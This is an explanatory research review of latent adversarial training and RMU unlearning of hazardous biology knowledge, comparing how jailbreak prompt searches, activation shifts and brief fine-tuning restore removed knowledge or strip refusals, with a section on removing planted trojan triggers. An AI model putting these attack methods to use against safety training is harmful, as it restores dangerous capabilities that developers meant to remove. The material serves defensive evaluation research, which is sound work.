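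The rates also depend on the grader. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the replies marked as successful attacks were false positives. A second grader, from the HarmBench benchmark, tended to mark more attacks as successful. PAIR's success rate against the Llama-2 model with only the embedding adversary was 17.7% under this grader, compared with 3.0% under StrongReject. The methods ranked similarly under both graders. Sheshadri and colleagues also found prompts by hand that still got past the Llama-3 model.

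### Trojans with an unknown trigger

The largest gains in the paper came from removing trojans. Other researchers had planted hidden behaviours in five models, each of which gave helpful answers to harmful requests when a particular trigger appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove these behaviours without using the triggers. They compared a baseline of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies, with DPO under a latent adversary that pushed the model towards the harmful reply.

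A reward model scored the replies for safety, with higher scores for safer ones. When the trigger was present, the five models scored between −12.7 and −1.3 after DPO, and between 0.0 and 2.8 after DPO with LAT. In one of the five, DPO alone made the trojan slightly worse. Without the trigger, average scores were nearly the same, at 4.0 and 3.9, and LAT lowered MMLU scores by less than one point. LAT's search over activations apparently found and suppressed behaviour that ordinary prompts never brought out.

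The trojan and refusal results are encouraging about RMU-LAT's resistance to input attacks, because they show that training against shifted activations can protect a model from prompts that were not in its training data. But in both cases, unlike in RMU-LAT, the loss depends on the model's replies and the adversary acts at four layers spread through the network. None of the refusal, trojan or Harry Potter experiments included an attacker who fine-tunes the model, so they provide no evidence about resistance to fine-tuning, which had undone RMU with the least effort.

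Sheshadri and colleagues tested RMU-LAT itself only with the two-text relearning test. They ran no jailbreaks, prompt searches, or attacks on its embeddings or activations, though they list embedding-space attacks, latent-space attacks and fine-tuning on a few examples among the methods they would like future safety evaluations to use.

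## What happened when the combination was retested?

In 2024, the strongest attack tested on RMU-LAT was a brief fine-tune on two texts. Che, Casper and colleagues gave it a much harder test in February 2025, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. This time, RMU-LAT removed less knowledge than plain RMU before any attack. The strongest attack then restored about 84% of the accuracy that RMU-LAT had removed, compared with about 70% for plain RMU.

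Che and colleagues mainly argued for a different way of testing models for dangerous abilities. Most testers search for prompts that bring out an ability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Che and colleagues propose that testers also attack a model's activations and weights, even if users will only ever send prompts, much as engineers design buildings for loads well above those they expect. They tried this on models trained with eight unlearning methods, including RMU-LAT.

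### The models and the attacks

Every model in the unlearning experiments started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the aim was to remove only biology knowledge. Each method used 1,600 texts from the biology forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikitext. Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints (copies of the weights) at even intervals during each method's training. They also included one model released by the developers of another method, for a total of 65 models.

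Besides RMU and RMU-LAT, they trained models with six methods:

- Gradient difference (GradDiff) raises the prediction error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.
- Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise.
- Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject.
- Representation rerouting (RR) turns activations on hazardous text at right angles to their original direction.
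- PullBack & proJect (PB&J) removes the directions in the activations that matter most for the forget set and least for other text.
- Tamper attack resistance (TAR) trains the model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it.

They then attacked the models in eleven ways, five through the input and six by tampering:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a string with the help of gradients | 10–50 backward and 5,120–25,600 forward passes |
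| AutoPrompt | Runs an older search of the same kind | 10–50 backward and 2,560–12,800 forward passes |
| BEAST | Builds a string token by token, guided by perplexity | 630 forward passes |
| PAIR, adapted | Has a second model write and improve a string | 1,920 forward passes |
| Human prompt | Adds a hand-written prefix | None |
| Embedding attack | Shifts the embeddings of the line that introduces the test | 600 passes each way |
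| Latent attack | Shifts the layer-5 activations of the same line | 600 passes each way |
| Pruning | Removes the 15% of weights that score lowest for importance | 224 forward passes |
| Benign fine-tuning | Trains LoRA matrices on Wikitext | 50 updates |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains LoRA matrices on biology papers | 16–50 updates |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights on biology papers | 1–25 updates |

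An attack tailored to one question can make the model choose the right letter whether or not it knows the answer, so Che and colleagues looked for a single string or shift that worked on all questions. Because the right letter varies between questions, a gain across the whole test is better evidence that the model still has the knowledge. They developed these attacks on 64 held-out WMDP questions. For the fine-tuning attacks, they used biology papers from either the forget set or WMDP's harmless biology collection.

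The latent attack resembles the adversary in RMU-LAT but is more constrained. It uses one shift for all questions instead of a new one for each text, and applies it only to the line before the question. It therefore affects the question's activations only indirectly, when later tokens attend to that line. A model could withstand this attack and still fail against the kind of shift used in its training.

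### The unlearning score

To compare the methods, Che and colleagues combined forgetting and side effects in one number:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP accuracy − drop in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP accuracy − chance)

General ability is a weighted average of MMLU (25%), AGIEval (25%) and MT-Bench divided by ten (50%). MT-Bench gets the most weight because it is the only one that measures fluency. The unlearning score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that falls to chance on WMDP without losing any general ability.

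The original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio and 0.65 on general ability. RMU-LAT lowered these to 32% and 0.60, for a score of (0.38 − 0.05) ÷ 0.45, or 0.73. Plain RMU lowered them by 0.44 and 0.06, for a score of 0.84. Compared with plain RMU, RMU-LAT loses 0.13 because it lowers WMDP-Bio accuracy less, and regains only 0.02 because it reduces general ability slightly less.

The score measures the model before anyone attacks it. ELM had one of the highest scores, 0.95, yet the strongest tampering attack restored its original WMDP accuracy. Che and colleagues also used the score to choose which of each method's eight checkpoints to report, so they may have passed over a checkpoint that resisted attack better but had lost more general ability.

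### RMU-LAT against plain RMU

These are the results for the best checkpoint of each method (in %, except for MT-Bench and the unlearning score):

| | Original model | RMU | RMU-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio before attack | 70 | 26 | 32 |
| WMDP-Bio, best input attack | 75 | 34 | 39 |
| WMDP-Bio, best tampering attack | 71 | 57 | 64 |
| Recovered share, input | – | 18 | 18 |
| Recovered share, tampering | – | 70 | 84 |
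| MMLU | 64 | 59 | 60 |
| AGIEval | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| MT-Bench | 7.8 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Unlearning score | 0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Rounding can't explain the gap between the two tampering shares. Because the accuracies are rounded to whole percentage points, the share could be anywhere from 68% to 73% for RMU and from 82% to 87% for RMU-LAT.

In points, though, the two models regained almost the same amount under tampering, 31 for RMU and 32 for RMU-LAT. As in 2024, the shares differ mainly because the models started from different accuracies, but this time RMU-LAT started from the higher one. The main change between the two tests was which model had forgotten more before the attack. Neither test clearly shows that the adversary changed how many points an attack could recover.

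In the retest, RMU-LAT regained about 32 points, five more than it would have at plain RMU's rate of recovery. In 2024, it had regained 4.5 points fewer than expected on biology. The two deviations are almost equal and opposite, as might happen if the adversary had little effect on recovery.

Training against shifted activations should help most against input attacks, but here too the results hardly differed. The best input attack raised RMU's score by eight points and RMU-LAT's by seven. These attacks were too weak to reveal much of a difference, however. Łucki and colleagues had raised an RMU model's biology accuracy by 24 points with a prompt search adapted to get around RMU's noise, whereas Che and colleagues describe a standard GCG search with at most 50 gradient computations. The best input attack also raised the original model's score by five points, although that model had no unlearned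 knowledge to recover, so some of the seven or eight points may come from better test-taking.

### How much fine-tuning did the attackers need?

In their summary table, Che and colleagues report only the strongest attack in each group. For RMU-LAT, the strongest tampering attack was probably a fine-tune, since they found fine-tuning especially effective at restoring the knowledge. The 64% figure is therefore little help in judging how well RMU-LAT withstood shifts to its embeddings or activations.

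Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 gradient steps and 128 texts, and they state in the abstract that fine-tuning can easily undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. But their appendix lists nine fine-tuning attacks on the unlearned models, four of which used 400 texts and ran for 25 or 50 steps. RMU-LAT's 64% may have come from one of those longer runs.

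The broader point holds even if the 16-step limit does not. One of the nine attacks, a single update on 64 harmless biology texts, raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. No attack gained that much on TAR, so TAR must be one of the two exceptions, and at most one of the other seven methods resisted the attack. A 25-point rise means over 300 more correct answers on the biology test, far more than a model could learn from one update on those texts.

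The other methods did no better than the two forms of RMU, apart from TAR:

| Method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered share, tampering | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 |
| RMU-LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 7.1 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 7.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 7.1 |
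| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 1.3 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 7.6 |

Among the methods that left a usable model, plain RMU resisted tampering best, and RMU-LAT tied with PB&J for second. RMU-LAT's result was poor compared with plain RMU's but ordinary for the field in early 2025. The order was quite different under input attacks, where RMU-LAT ended with the highest accuracy of all eight methods, partly because it also started with the highest.

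### The method that resisted fine-tuning

TAR builds the fine-tuning attacker into training. At each training step it simulates an attacker who takes 16 fine-tuning steps, then adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. The strongest tampering attack raised its WMDP accuracy from 28% to only 36%. (Che and colleagues also write that one of the nine fine-tuning attacks gained more than ten points on TAR, which doesn't fit the eight-point rise in their own table.)

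But TAR had almost destroyed the model's ability to hold a conversation. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.8 to 1.2, on a scale that starts at 1. This fall is the main reason TAR's unlearning score was only 0.09, since the WMDP drop alone would have given 0.93. Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness unremarkable because the model lost so much of its conversational ability.

Damage to the model doesn't fully explain TAR's robustness. GradDiff left its model just as incoherent, with an MT-Bench score of 1.3 and slightly lower MMLU accuracy than TAR (52% against 54%). But an attacker could still raise the GradDiff model's WMDP accuracy from 25% to 67%. So TAR's simulated attacks probably made it harder to restore the model's hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning. The retest doesn't show whether a gentler version could do this without ruining the model.

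### How far do the results carry over to other attacks and tests?

Che and colleagues also asked whether success with one attack predicts success with another. They measured how much each of the eleven attacks raised the score of each of the 65 models, then applied principal component analysis. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation, so a model that is weak to one attack is often weak to others. The main exception was fine-tuning on biology papers. The results of input attacks correlated strongly with each other (0.78 to 0.97), and attacks on embeddings and activations tended to succeed on the same models as input attacks.

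For RMU-LAT, this means resistance to shifted activations would be a fairly good sign of resistance to prompts but a poor sign of resistance to fine-tuning. The statistics overstate the evidence, because eight checkpoints from one training run are not independent. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and use their p-values only as a rough guide.

Although fine-tuning attacks followed a different pattern from input attacks, they gave a cautious upper estimate of what prompts could achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers did at least as well as the best input attack. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, checked this with a private input attack that most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

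The institute also has its own test of dual-use biology. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.64 with WMDP scores, so WMDP accuracy accounted for about 41% of the variation. Che and colleagues found that, for most attacks, a model's vulnerability to tampering on WMDP helped very little in predicting the rest. They conclude that tampering attacks can show how a model will fare against other attacks but not necessarily how it will do on other tasks.

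This limits what the 64% can show. An attacker who restores RMU-LAT's WMDP accuracy has certainly recovered knowledge that the training was supposed to remove, but the retest doesn't show how much of the model's performance on other tests of dangerous biology also returns.

### How do the two tests differ?

Sheshadri and colleagues had tested RMU-LAT under quite different conditions:

| | 2024 test | 2025 retest |
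|---|---|---|
| Model | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Knowledge removed | Biology and cybersecurity | Biology |
| Layers trained | 5, 6 and 7 | 5, 6 and 7 |
| Target length c | 6.5 | 20 |
| Retain weight α | 1,200 | 90 |
| Training runs per method | 3 | 1 |
| Choice of checkpoint | No selection by unlearning score | Best of eight by unlearning score |
| Place of the adversary | Just before the RMU layer | Not listed |
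| Perturbation bound | Chosen by a search, value not listed | Not listed |
| Fine-tuning attacks | One, with 2 texts and up to 20 steps | Nine, with 64–400 texts and 1–50 steps |
| Other attacks | None | Five on the input, three on embeddings, activations or weights |

The larger attack budget helps explain why the attacks recovered more knowledge in 2025, but not why RMU-LAT did worse than RMU. Both models faced the same attacks, and RMU-LAT was six points behind before they began, so the difference must come from the training or from chance.

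Variation between training runs could plausibly explain the six-point gap, because each method was trained only once. The choice of questions can't explain a gap that large on a test with 1,273 of them. In 2024, single runs of plain RMU typically differed from their mean biology score by almost five points. If runs on Llama-3 vary as much, it would not be surprising to see a six-point gap between one run of each method, or to see the order change in a second attempt.

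The settings are the other likely cause. The target was three times as long as in 2024, and the weight on ordinary text was 13 times smaller. When the target is much longer than the original activations, the forget loss at the start of training grows roughly with the square of the target's length, so the two changes together could increase the forget loss relative to the loss on ordinary text by a factor of about 100. The actual effect depends on how long Llama-3's activations are. Plain RMU worked with these settings, since it reached 26%, about the level of guessing.

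RMU-LAT used the same layers, coefficients, learning rate and batch size as plain RMU. The project's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, LLM-GAT, released plain RMU models with the same values in their names. Che and colleagues say they tuned the listed settings to get gradual progress over eight checkpoints and a high unlearning score at the end. The identical values suggest that they tuned plain RMU and reused its settings for RMU-LAT. Those settings may not suit RMU-LAT, in which an adversary works against RMU.

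The adversary's settings matter most, but the appendix doesn't give its bound, number of search steps or layer. If Che and colleagues carried the bound over from Zephyr-7B, it may have been too small relative to a target of length 20. RMU-LAT would then have been almost the same as RMU, and the six-point difference would be mostly chance. If the bound was too large, the adversary could have kept the model from unlearning properly, as Sheshadri and colleagues had seen when they moved the adversary to an earlier layer. The model would then forget less and lose slightly less general ability. The retest shows this pattern on MMLU and MT-Bench, but not on AGIEval.

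The choice of checkpoint is a weaker explanation. A rule that rewards general ability could have picked an RMU-LAT checkpoint from early in training, before the forgetting was complete. But Jang and colleagues later tested the last checkpoint and measured 30% on WMDP-Bio, so accuracy was still above chance at the end of training.

A poorly tuned adversary, ordinary variation between runs, or both could account for the reversal, so the retest is weak evidence that latent adversarial training makes RMU worse. It is better evidence that the gain in forgetting from 2024 can fail to reappear on another model of similar size, even when the team applying the method knows it well.

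A fairer comparison would train several pairs of models, publish the adversary's settings, and attack RMU and RMU-LAT models that start from the same WMDP accuracy. Che and colleagues released all eight checkpoints of each method with a file of full results, so other researchers can look for checkpoints with matching accuracy without training new models. That comparison would still include only one training run of each method.

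### How independent was the retest?

Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Ewart co-wrote both papers, so the retest is not an outside replication. Casper and Hadfield-Menell jointly advised the 2024 work, and Ewart was one of its core contributors. Casper shared first authorship of the 2025 paper with Che.

The overlap in authorship is one reason to give the result more credence, because researchers seldom have a motive to make their own method look worse than the one it was meant to improve, and these three knew how to configure it. The 2025 paper does promote tampering attacks as a way of testing models, and its case is stronger if the attacks succeed. But that is true for every method in the comparison, so it gives no reason to expect RMU-LAT to do worse than RMU.

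The team also included developers of other methods: Gandikota (ELM), Rosati (RepNoise) and McKinney (PB&J). The UK AI Security Institute's private attack was arguably the most independent part of the study, because authors outside the institute did not have its details. But the study used that attack to check whether the success of tampering attacks predicts the success of prompt attacks, and the published summary gives no separate result for RMU-LAT.

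### Other tests of the combination

In June 2025 Jang and colleagues tested the released Llama-3 models with prompts alone. They reworded the WMDP-Bio questions as conversations and poems, translated them, replaced technical terms, and put irrelevant text before each question. They took each model's answers both from the text it wrote and from the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters.

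None of the rewording recovered the knowledge from RMU-LAT, whose accuracy was 30% on the original questions and stayed between about 25% and 32% on the reworded ones. The prompts were simple, but adding irrelevant Hindi text raised the accuracy of a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with ELM from about 30% to 57%. Plain RMU resisted the same prompts as well as RMU-LAT did, so the test provides no evidence that the adversary added any protection.

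Jang and colleagues also suspect that RMU-LAT's resistance partly reflects a general loss of ability. It scored 50% on tinyMMLU, a 100-question subset of MMLU, compared with 56% for the Llama-3 model with plain RMU. But 100 questions give only a rough measure, and Che and colleagues had found the two methods within a point of each other on the full MMLU, though possibly at different checkpoints.

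The 2025 retest also covered latent adversarial training for refusals. Che and colleagues applied the same kinds of attack to nine Llama-3 models that other groups had trained. One, from Sheshadri and colleagues, was by Che and colleagues' account among the most jailbreak-resistant open models of its time. The attacks succeeded against every safety-trained model in the set, and the most effective were fine-tuning and Cascade, a private multi-turn attack. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 64 examples and 16 steps. The 2024 paper had tested its refusal models only with prompts, so this experiment filled a gap, though it did not involve RMU.

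More recent work tends to test RMU without latent adversarial training. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026) uses three jailbreaks to test models unlearned with RMU or one of four other methods on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, but it does not include RMU-LAT.

The Zephyr-7B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released is the only public RMU-LAT model from the original experiment. Its Hugging Face listing showed only 5 downloads, compared with 452 for their jailbreak-resistant Llama-3 model. Nobody appears to have published an attack on it, so the version of RMU-LAT that looked best in 2024 has not been tested against the strong fine-tuning attacks of 2025. The two-text attack of 2024 remains the only published test of that version's resistance on cybersecurity.

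## Can training against shifted activations protect against changed weights?

The adversary in RMU-LAT adds a vector to the activations without changing the weights, while a fine-tuning attacker changes the weights, which changes the activations. Latent adversarial training can protect against fine-tuning only if the two kinds of change produce similar activations.

### A weight change as a shift

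One linear layer is enough to compare them. The layer reads an activation h, multiplies it by its weight matrix W and adds the result to the running sum, giving h + Wh. If fine-tuning changes W to W + D, the layer gives:

h + Wh + Dh

The weight change shifts the activation by Dh. A latent adversary at the same point would produce h + Wh + δ, where δ has length at most ε. The shift Dh has no such bound, and it depends on the text.

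Suppose D multiplies the first entry of a vector by 0.3 and the second by −0.4, and ε is 1:

| Activation h | Shift Dh | Length of the shift | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | Yes |
| (0, 2) | (0, −0.8) | 0.8 | Yes |
| (0, 5) | (0, −2) | 2.0 | No |

The largest factor by which D can stretch a vector, written ‖D‖, is 0.4 in this example. The shift is therefore at most 0.4 times as long as the activation, so it stays within the bound for every activation of length 2.5 or less. In general, LAT covers the weight change at this layer if ‖D‖ is at most ε divided by the length of the longest activation on hazardous text.

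Within that region, the latent adversary is stronger than the fine-tuning attacker because it can choose a new shift for every text, while the attacker has to use the same D for all of them. A model that withstands every shift up to length ε also withstands Dh, however the attacker found D. In practice the guarantee is weaker, because PGD does not always find the worst shift and the training covers only a sample of hazardous texts.

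LAT should therefore help most against fine-tuning with few updates and a low learning rate. It should help less as the attacker trains for longer, because D can keep growing.

### Changes in the wrong place

The position of a weight change matters as much as its size. In RMU-LAT, the adversary probably shifts activations just before layer ℓ, and the MLP in layer ℓ learns to cancel those shifts. This protects against weight changes in earlier layers, whose effects reach layer ℓ as shifts in its input. But a fine-tuning attacker can also change the MLP that provides this protection.

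RMU's random direction u gives a simple example. Suppose the last matrix of that MLP, W, writes the whole target c·u into the activations. The attacker can use the weight change:

D = −u·uᵀ·W

The matrix u·uᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that points along u. The weight change removes that part from the MLP's output. This change has rank 1, so even the smallest LoRA pair could express it.

On hazardous text it shifts the activation by about −c·u, which has length 6.5 at the setting used for Zephyr-7B. A latent adversary would need a bound of at least 6.5 to make the same shift at that point. But activations in the model's early layers are shorter than 6.5, so a bound that large would let the adversary overwrite them completely.

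Fine-tuning usually changes many layers at once, and their effects combine. With two layers, and h′ for the activation that originally left the first one, the total shift is:

D₂h′ + (I + W₂)D₁h + D₂D₁h

The first term is the second layer's own change. The second term is the first layer's shift after it passes through the original second layer, and the third comes from the two changes together. If each of 32 layers added a shift of 0.25 in the same direction, the total would be 8, even though each layer's own shift stayed within a bound of 1. Shifts in unrelated directions would add up to only about 1.4. But fine-tuning adjusts all the layers to reduce the same loss, so their shifts are likely to be partly aligned.

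### Random shifts are a different kind of protection

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) also shifts activations while training RMU models, but with random noise and on retain-set text. RMU-LAT shifts activations only on forget-set text.

An ordinary user's harmless question may contain a word from the forget set, and that one word can make an unlearned model answer badly. Dang and colleagues compare the word to a trojan's trigger, because RMU has trained the model to associate it with the random target, so it disrupts the answer wherever it appears. Their method, random noise augmentation, adds small, independent Gaussian noise to the activations on retain-set text to make the model less sensitive to such words.

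They treat the stray word as a small random shift e in the question's activations. To a first approximation, this shift changes the output by J·e, where J is the derivative of the output with respect to those activations, so a smaller J makes the output steadier. They report that the noise makes unlearned models significantly more robust to stray words without weakening the forgetting or harming ordinary performance.

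Random noise would be a weak substitute for the adversary on hazardous text. If moving an activation along one direction restores the knowledge, an optimised shift of length 1 can move the activation by 1 along that direction. In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, a random shift of the same length typically moves it by only about 1/64.

Dang and colleagues did not test RMU-LAT, and their threat model covers only users who send ordinary prompts. RMU-LAT's retain loss does nothing to keep ordinary answers stable when activations shift. Their method suggests a way to fix this, but it gives no reason to expect protection against fine-tuning.

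### Adversaries throughout the network

When Che and colleagues retested RMU-LAT and analyzed attack patterns, they found that fine-tuning on biology papers differed from the other attacks. This fits the argument from the linear layer. But RMU-LAT applies its adversary at one early layer and trains only three MLPs, so its failure doesn't settle whether a broader form of LAT would do better.

*Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested a broader form, though not with RMU. It used circuit breaking (CB), the method called representation rerouting in the retest, and trained LoRA matrices at layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. A second version, CB+LAT, added latent adversaries at the same six layers, with four search steps per training step.

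They compared both with models that had never seen most of the hazardous text. For this, they trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A language model listed key terms from WMDP's biology forget set, and the stronger of two filters removed every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The weaker filter differed only in the final training stage, where a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some.

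The comparison came out differently for different attacks:

| Attack | Which held up better |
|---|---|
| Prompt with 16 example questions and answers | Circuit breaking |
| GCG prompt search | Filtering, on average |
| Shifted activations, multiple-choice test | CB+LAT |
| Shifted activations, test without answer options | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Filtering, by a wide margin |
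| Fine-tuning on Wikitext | Filtering |

CB and CB+LAT performed about equally well overall, but CB+LAT tended to resist some prompt attacks better and did best against shifted activations on the multiple-choice test. The authors suspect that the filtered models learned shortcuts for multiple-choice questions from the activation attack, since the attack failed when the options were hidden. Such shortcuts are easy to find in WMDP-Bio, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The main tests used the 868 questions that are harder to guess.

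Fine-tuning on Wikitext quickly undid both CB and CB+LAT, while the filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase. The attack with biology papers made two passes over the forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, which is much longer than any attack used on RMU-LAT. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing methods applied after training.

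The result is evidence that adding adversaries at more layers does not by itself protect against changed weights. It is indirect evidence about RMU-LAT, because circuit breaking uses a different forget loss and trains through LoRA. According to the paper that reports it, CB+LAT resembles TAR, and the key difference is what the simulated attacker can change, which in TAR is the weights.

### Why a model that never saw the data is useful

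Earlier tests of relearning on WMDP lacked a nearly identical model that had never learned the material. *Deep Ignorance* comes close to providing one, because its filtered and unfiltered models have the same architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens.

If a filtered model improves after fine-tuning on biology papers, most of the gain must be new learning, so it roughly measures how much an unlearned model could newly learn from the same papers. Suppose 100 steps of this fine-tuning raise the filtered model's accuracy by 2 points and the unlearned model's by 20. New learning can account for only about 2 of the unlearned model's 20 points, and most of the other 18 probably come from knowledge that survived unlearning. If unlearning had truly removed the knowledge, the model should learn the material no faster than the filtered one.

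Researchers could apply RMU and RMU-LAT to the released unfiltered model and make this comparison directly. The filtered models are an imperfect reference because some relevant text may have got past the filter, which also removed harmless biology and so could make new facts harder to learn. These models are also weak by current standards, since the team trained the unfiltered one only until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio.

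Filtering also has limits as a defence, because the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the test supplied one. Adding CB or CB+LAT made them much worse at using the passage, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The 10,000-step result also comes from the defence's own developers, again with Casper as one of the two lead authors, and they describe a single learning rate for the attack.

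### Why a few texts can restore so much

The linear layer also shows why fine-tuning on a few texts can affect so many others. After one update on a text with activation h₁, the weight change is D = −η·g·h₁ᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient at the layer's output. For another text, with activation h₂, the shift is:

D·h₂ = −η·g·(h₁·h₂)

The shift is proportional to the overlap between the two activations. If h₁ is (5, 1) and h₂ is (5, −1), the overlap is 25 − 1 = 24. The large first entry, which the texts share, contributes 25, while the small second entry, where they differ, lowers the total by only 1.

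RMU increases this overlap because it pushes all hazardous text towards the same vector. Updating the layers that receive that vector on one hazardous text should shift the others in much the same way. Cancelling a disturbance shared by all the texts requires this kind of shift. Latent adversarial training offers no obvious protection against this, because it pushes even more activations towards the same target.

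In May 2026, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* gave a more general account along these lines. The paper used principal component analysis to find the directions in which a model's activations on forget-set text vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest. The paper measured how far unlearning moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations along each component and how much of that movement relearning reversed.

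Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less along the minor ones. The pattern appeared for RMU and for each of the other unlearning losses they tried. Their approximate formula for the share reversed along a component is:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−k × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and k is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. Reaching 90% there would take 100 times as many steps.

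For RMU, the measurements are more convincing than the proof because they don't depend on the proof's assumption that the unlearning target is small random noise. RMU's target is a single fixed vector, which works best when it is longer than the original activations.

### Changing the directions that are hard to restore

The same paper proposes minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss. It also tests two earlier techniques that can be added to unlearning. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) filters the dominant components out of each weight update. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for the small weight change that most increases the training loss, then trains the model to keep the loss low despite that change. SAM therefore resembles LAT, except that the adversary changes weights instead of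 activations.

The table gives accuracy on held-out questions after relearning (in %), with the recovered share in brackets:

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 (90%) | 49.8 (62%) | 64.3 (88%) |
| RMU with SAM | 53.5 (86%) | 49.0 (59%) | 65.6 (92%) |
| RMU with MCU | 53.9 (87%) | 48.7 (58%) | 54.9 (64%) |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5 (76%) | 47.6 (55%) | 37.4 (18%) |
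| RMU with CIR and MCU | 43.3 (45%) | 39.5 (23%) | 33.7 (5%) |

SAM made almost no difference to RMU. Evidently, training against changed weights instead of activations is not enough if the adversary makes only small changes to the current weights. MCU alone also did little on the two WMDP subjects, but combining it with CIR cut the recovered share by at least half on all three sets of facts.

Replacing RMU's loss with MLP Breaking, which pushes each MLP's output towards a right angle with its original output, gave the best results. With CIR and MCU, relearning recovered 18% of the lost accuracy in cybersecurity, 9% in biology and 12% on dates. MMLU accuracy stayed within about 1.3 points of the original model's 65.1%.

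MCU was not always the best addition. In cybersecurity, MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM ended at 28.5% after relearning, compared with 31.6% for CIR and MCU. Such differences are uncertain because the full sets have only 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, and holding out a fifth leaves about 41 and 29 for testing.

The researchers also tested an attacker who fine-tunes the weights to restore the model's original activations, which they describe as a strictly stronger threat than ordinary relearning. But against MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU, this attack raised cybersecurity accuracy to only 28.7%, less than ordinary relearning had. In biology, accuracy reached 28.0%, slightly higher than the 26.4% from ordinary relearning.

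*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* cites LAT but does not test it. Its results still suggest a problem for RMU-LAT, which keeps RMU's forget loss and has nothing to steer the changes made by unlearning towards minor components. The adversary could alter where those changes fall, since the model has to respond to the activation shifts it introduces. Measuring the components of an RMU-LAT model before and after relearning would show whether the adversary has this effect.

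### Defences against tuned attacks

A defence can also look strong because the attacker chose poor settings. To address this, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tuned the attacks separately for each model in *TamperBench*, where they tested 21 open models of up to about 8 billion weights against nine attacks. They ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model, varying the learning rate, length of training and other settings. They then picked the most harmful result among the trials that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most 10%.

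The study tested refusals rather than unlearning, so it is only indirect evidence about RMU-LAT. Removing a refusal is probably easier than restoring lost facts, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge it needs to answer. One of the models tested was a Llama-3-8B trained with LAT. It is probably the one Sheshadri and colleagues released, although the paper credits the method to them in one place and to Casper and colleagues in another.

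On the StrongReject scale, where 1 is the most harmful, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. After malicious attacks, the LAT model refused about as rarely as the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The attack on embeddings, which does not change the weights, had comparatively little effect on the larger models.

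Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weak attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Both defences prepare a model for harmful fine-tuning by simulating an attacker who changes weights, whereas LAT's simulated attacker shifts activations. Booster, for example, reduces how much the model would learn from one harmful training step. Against the weak attack, Booster lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and TAR lowered that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Both gave little protection against the full-strength LoRA attack, which was much stronger, and every model with either defence still scored at least 0.82.
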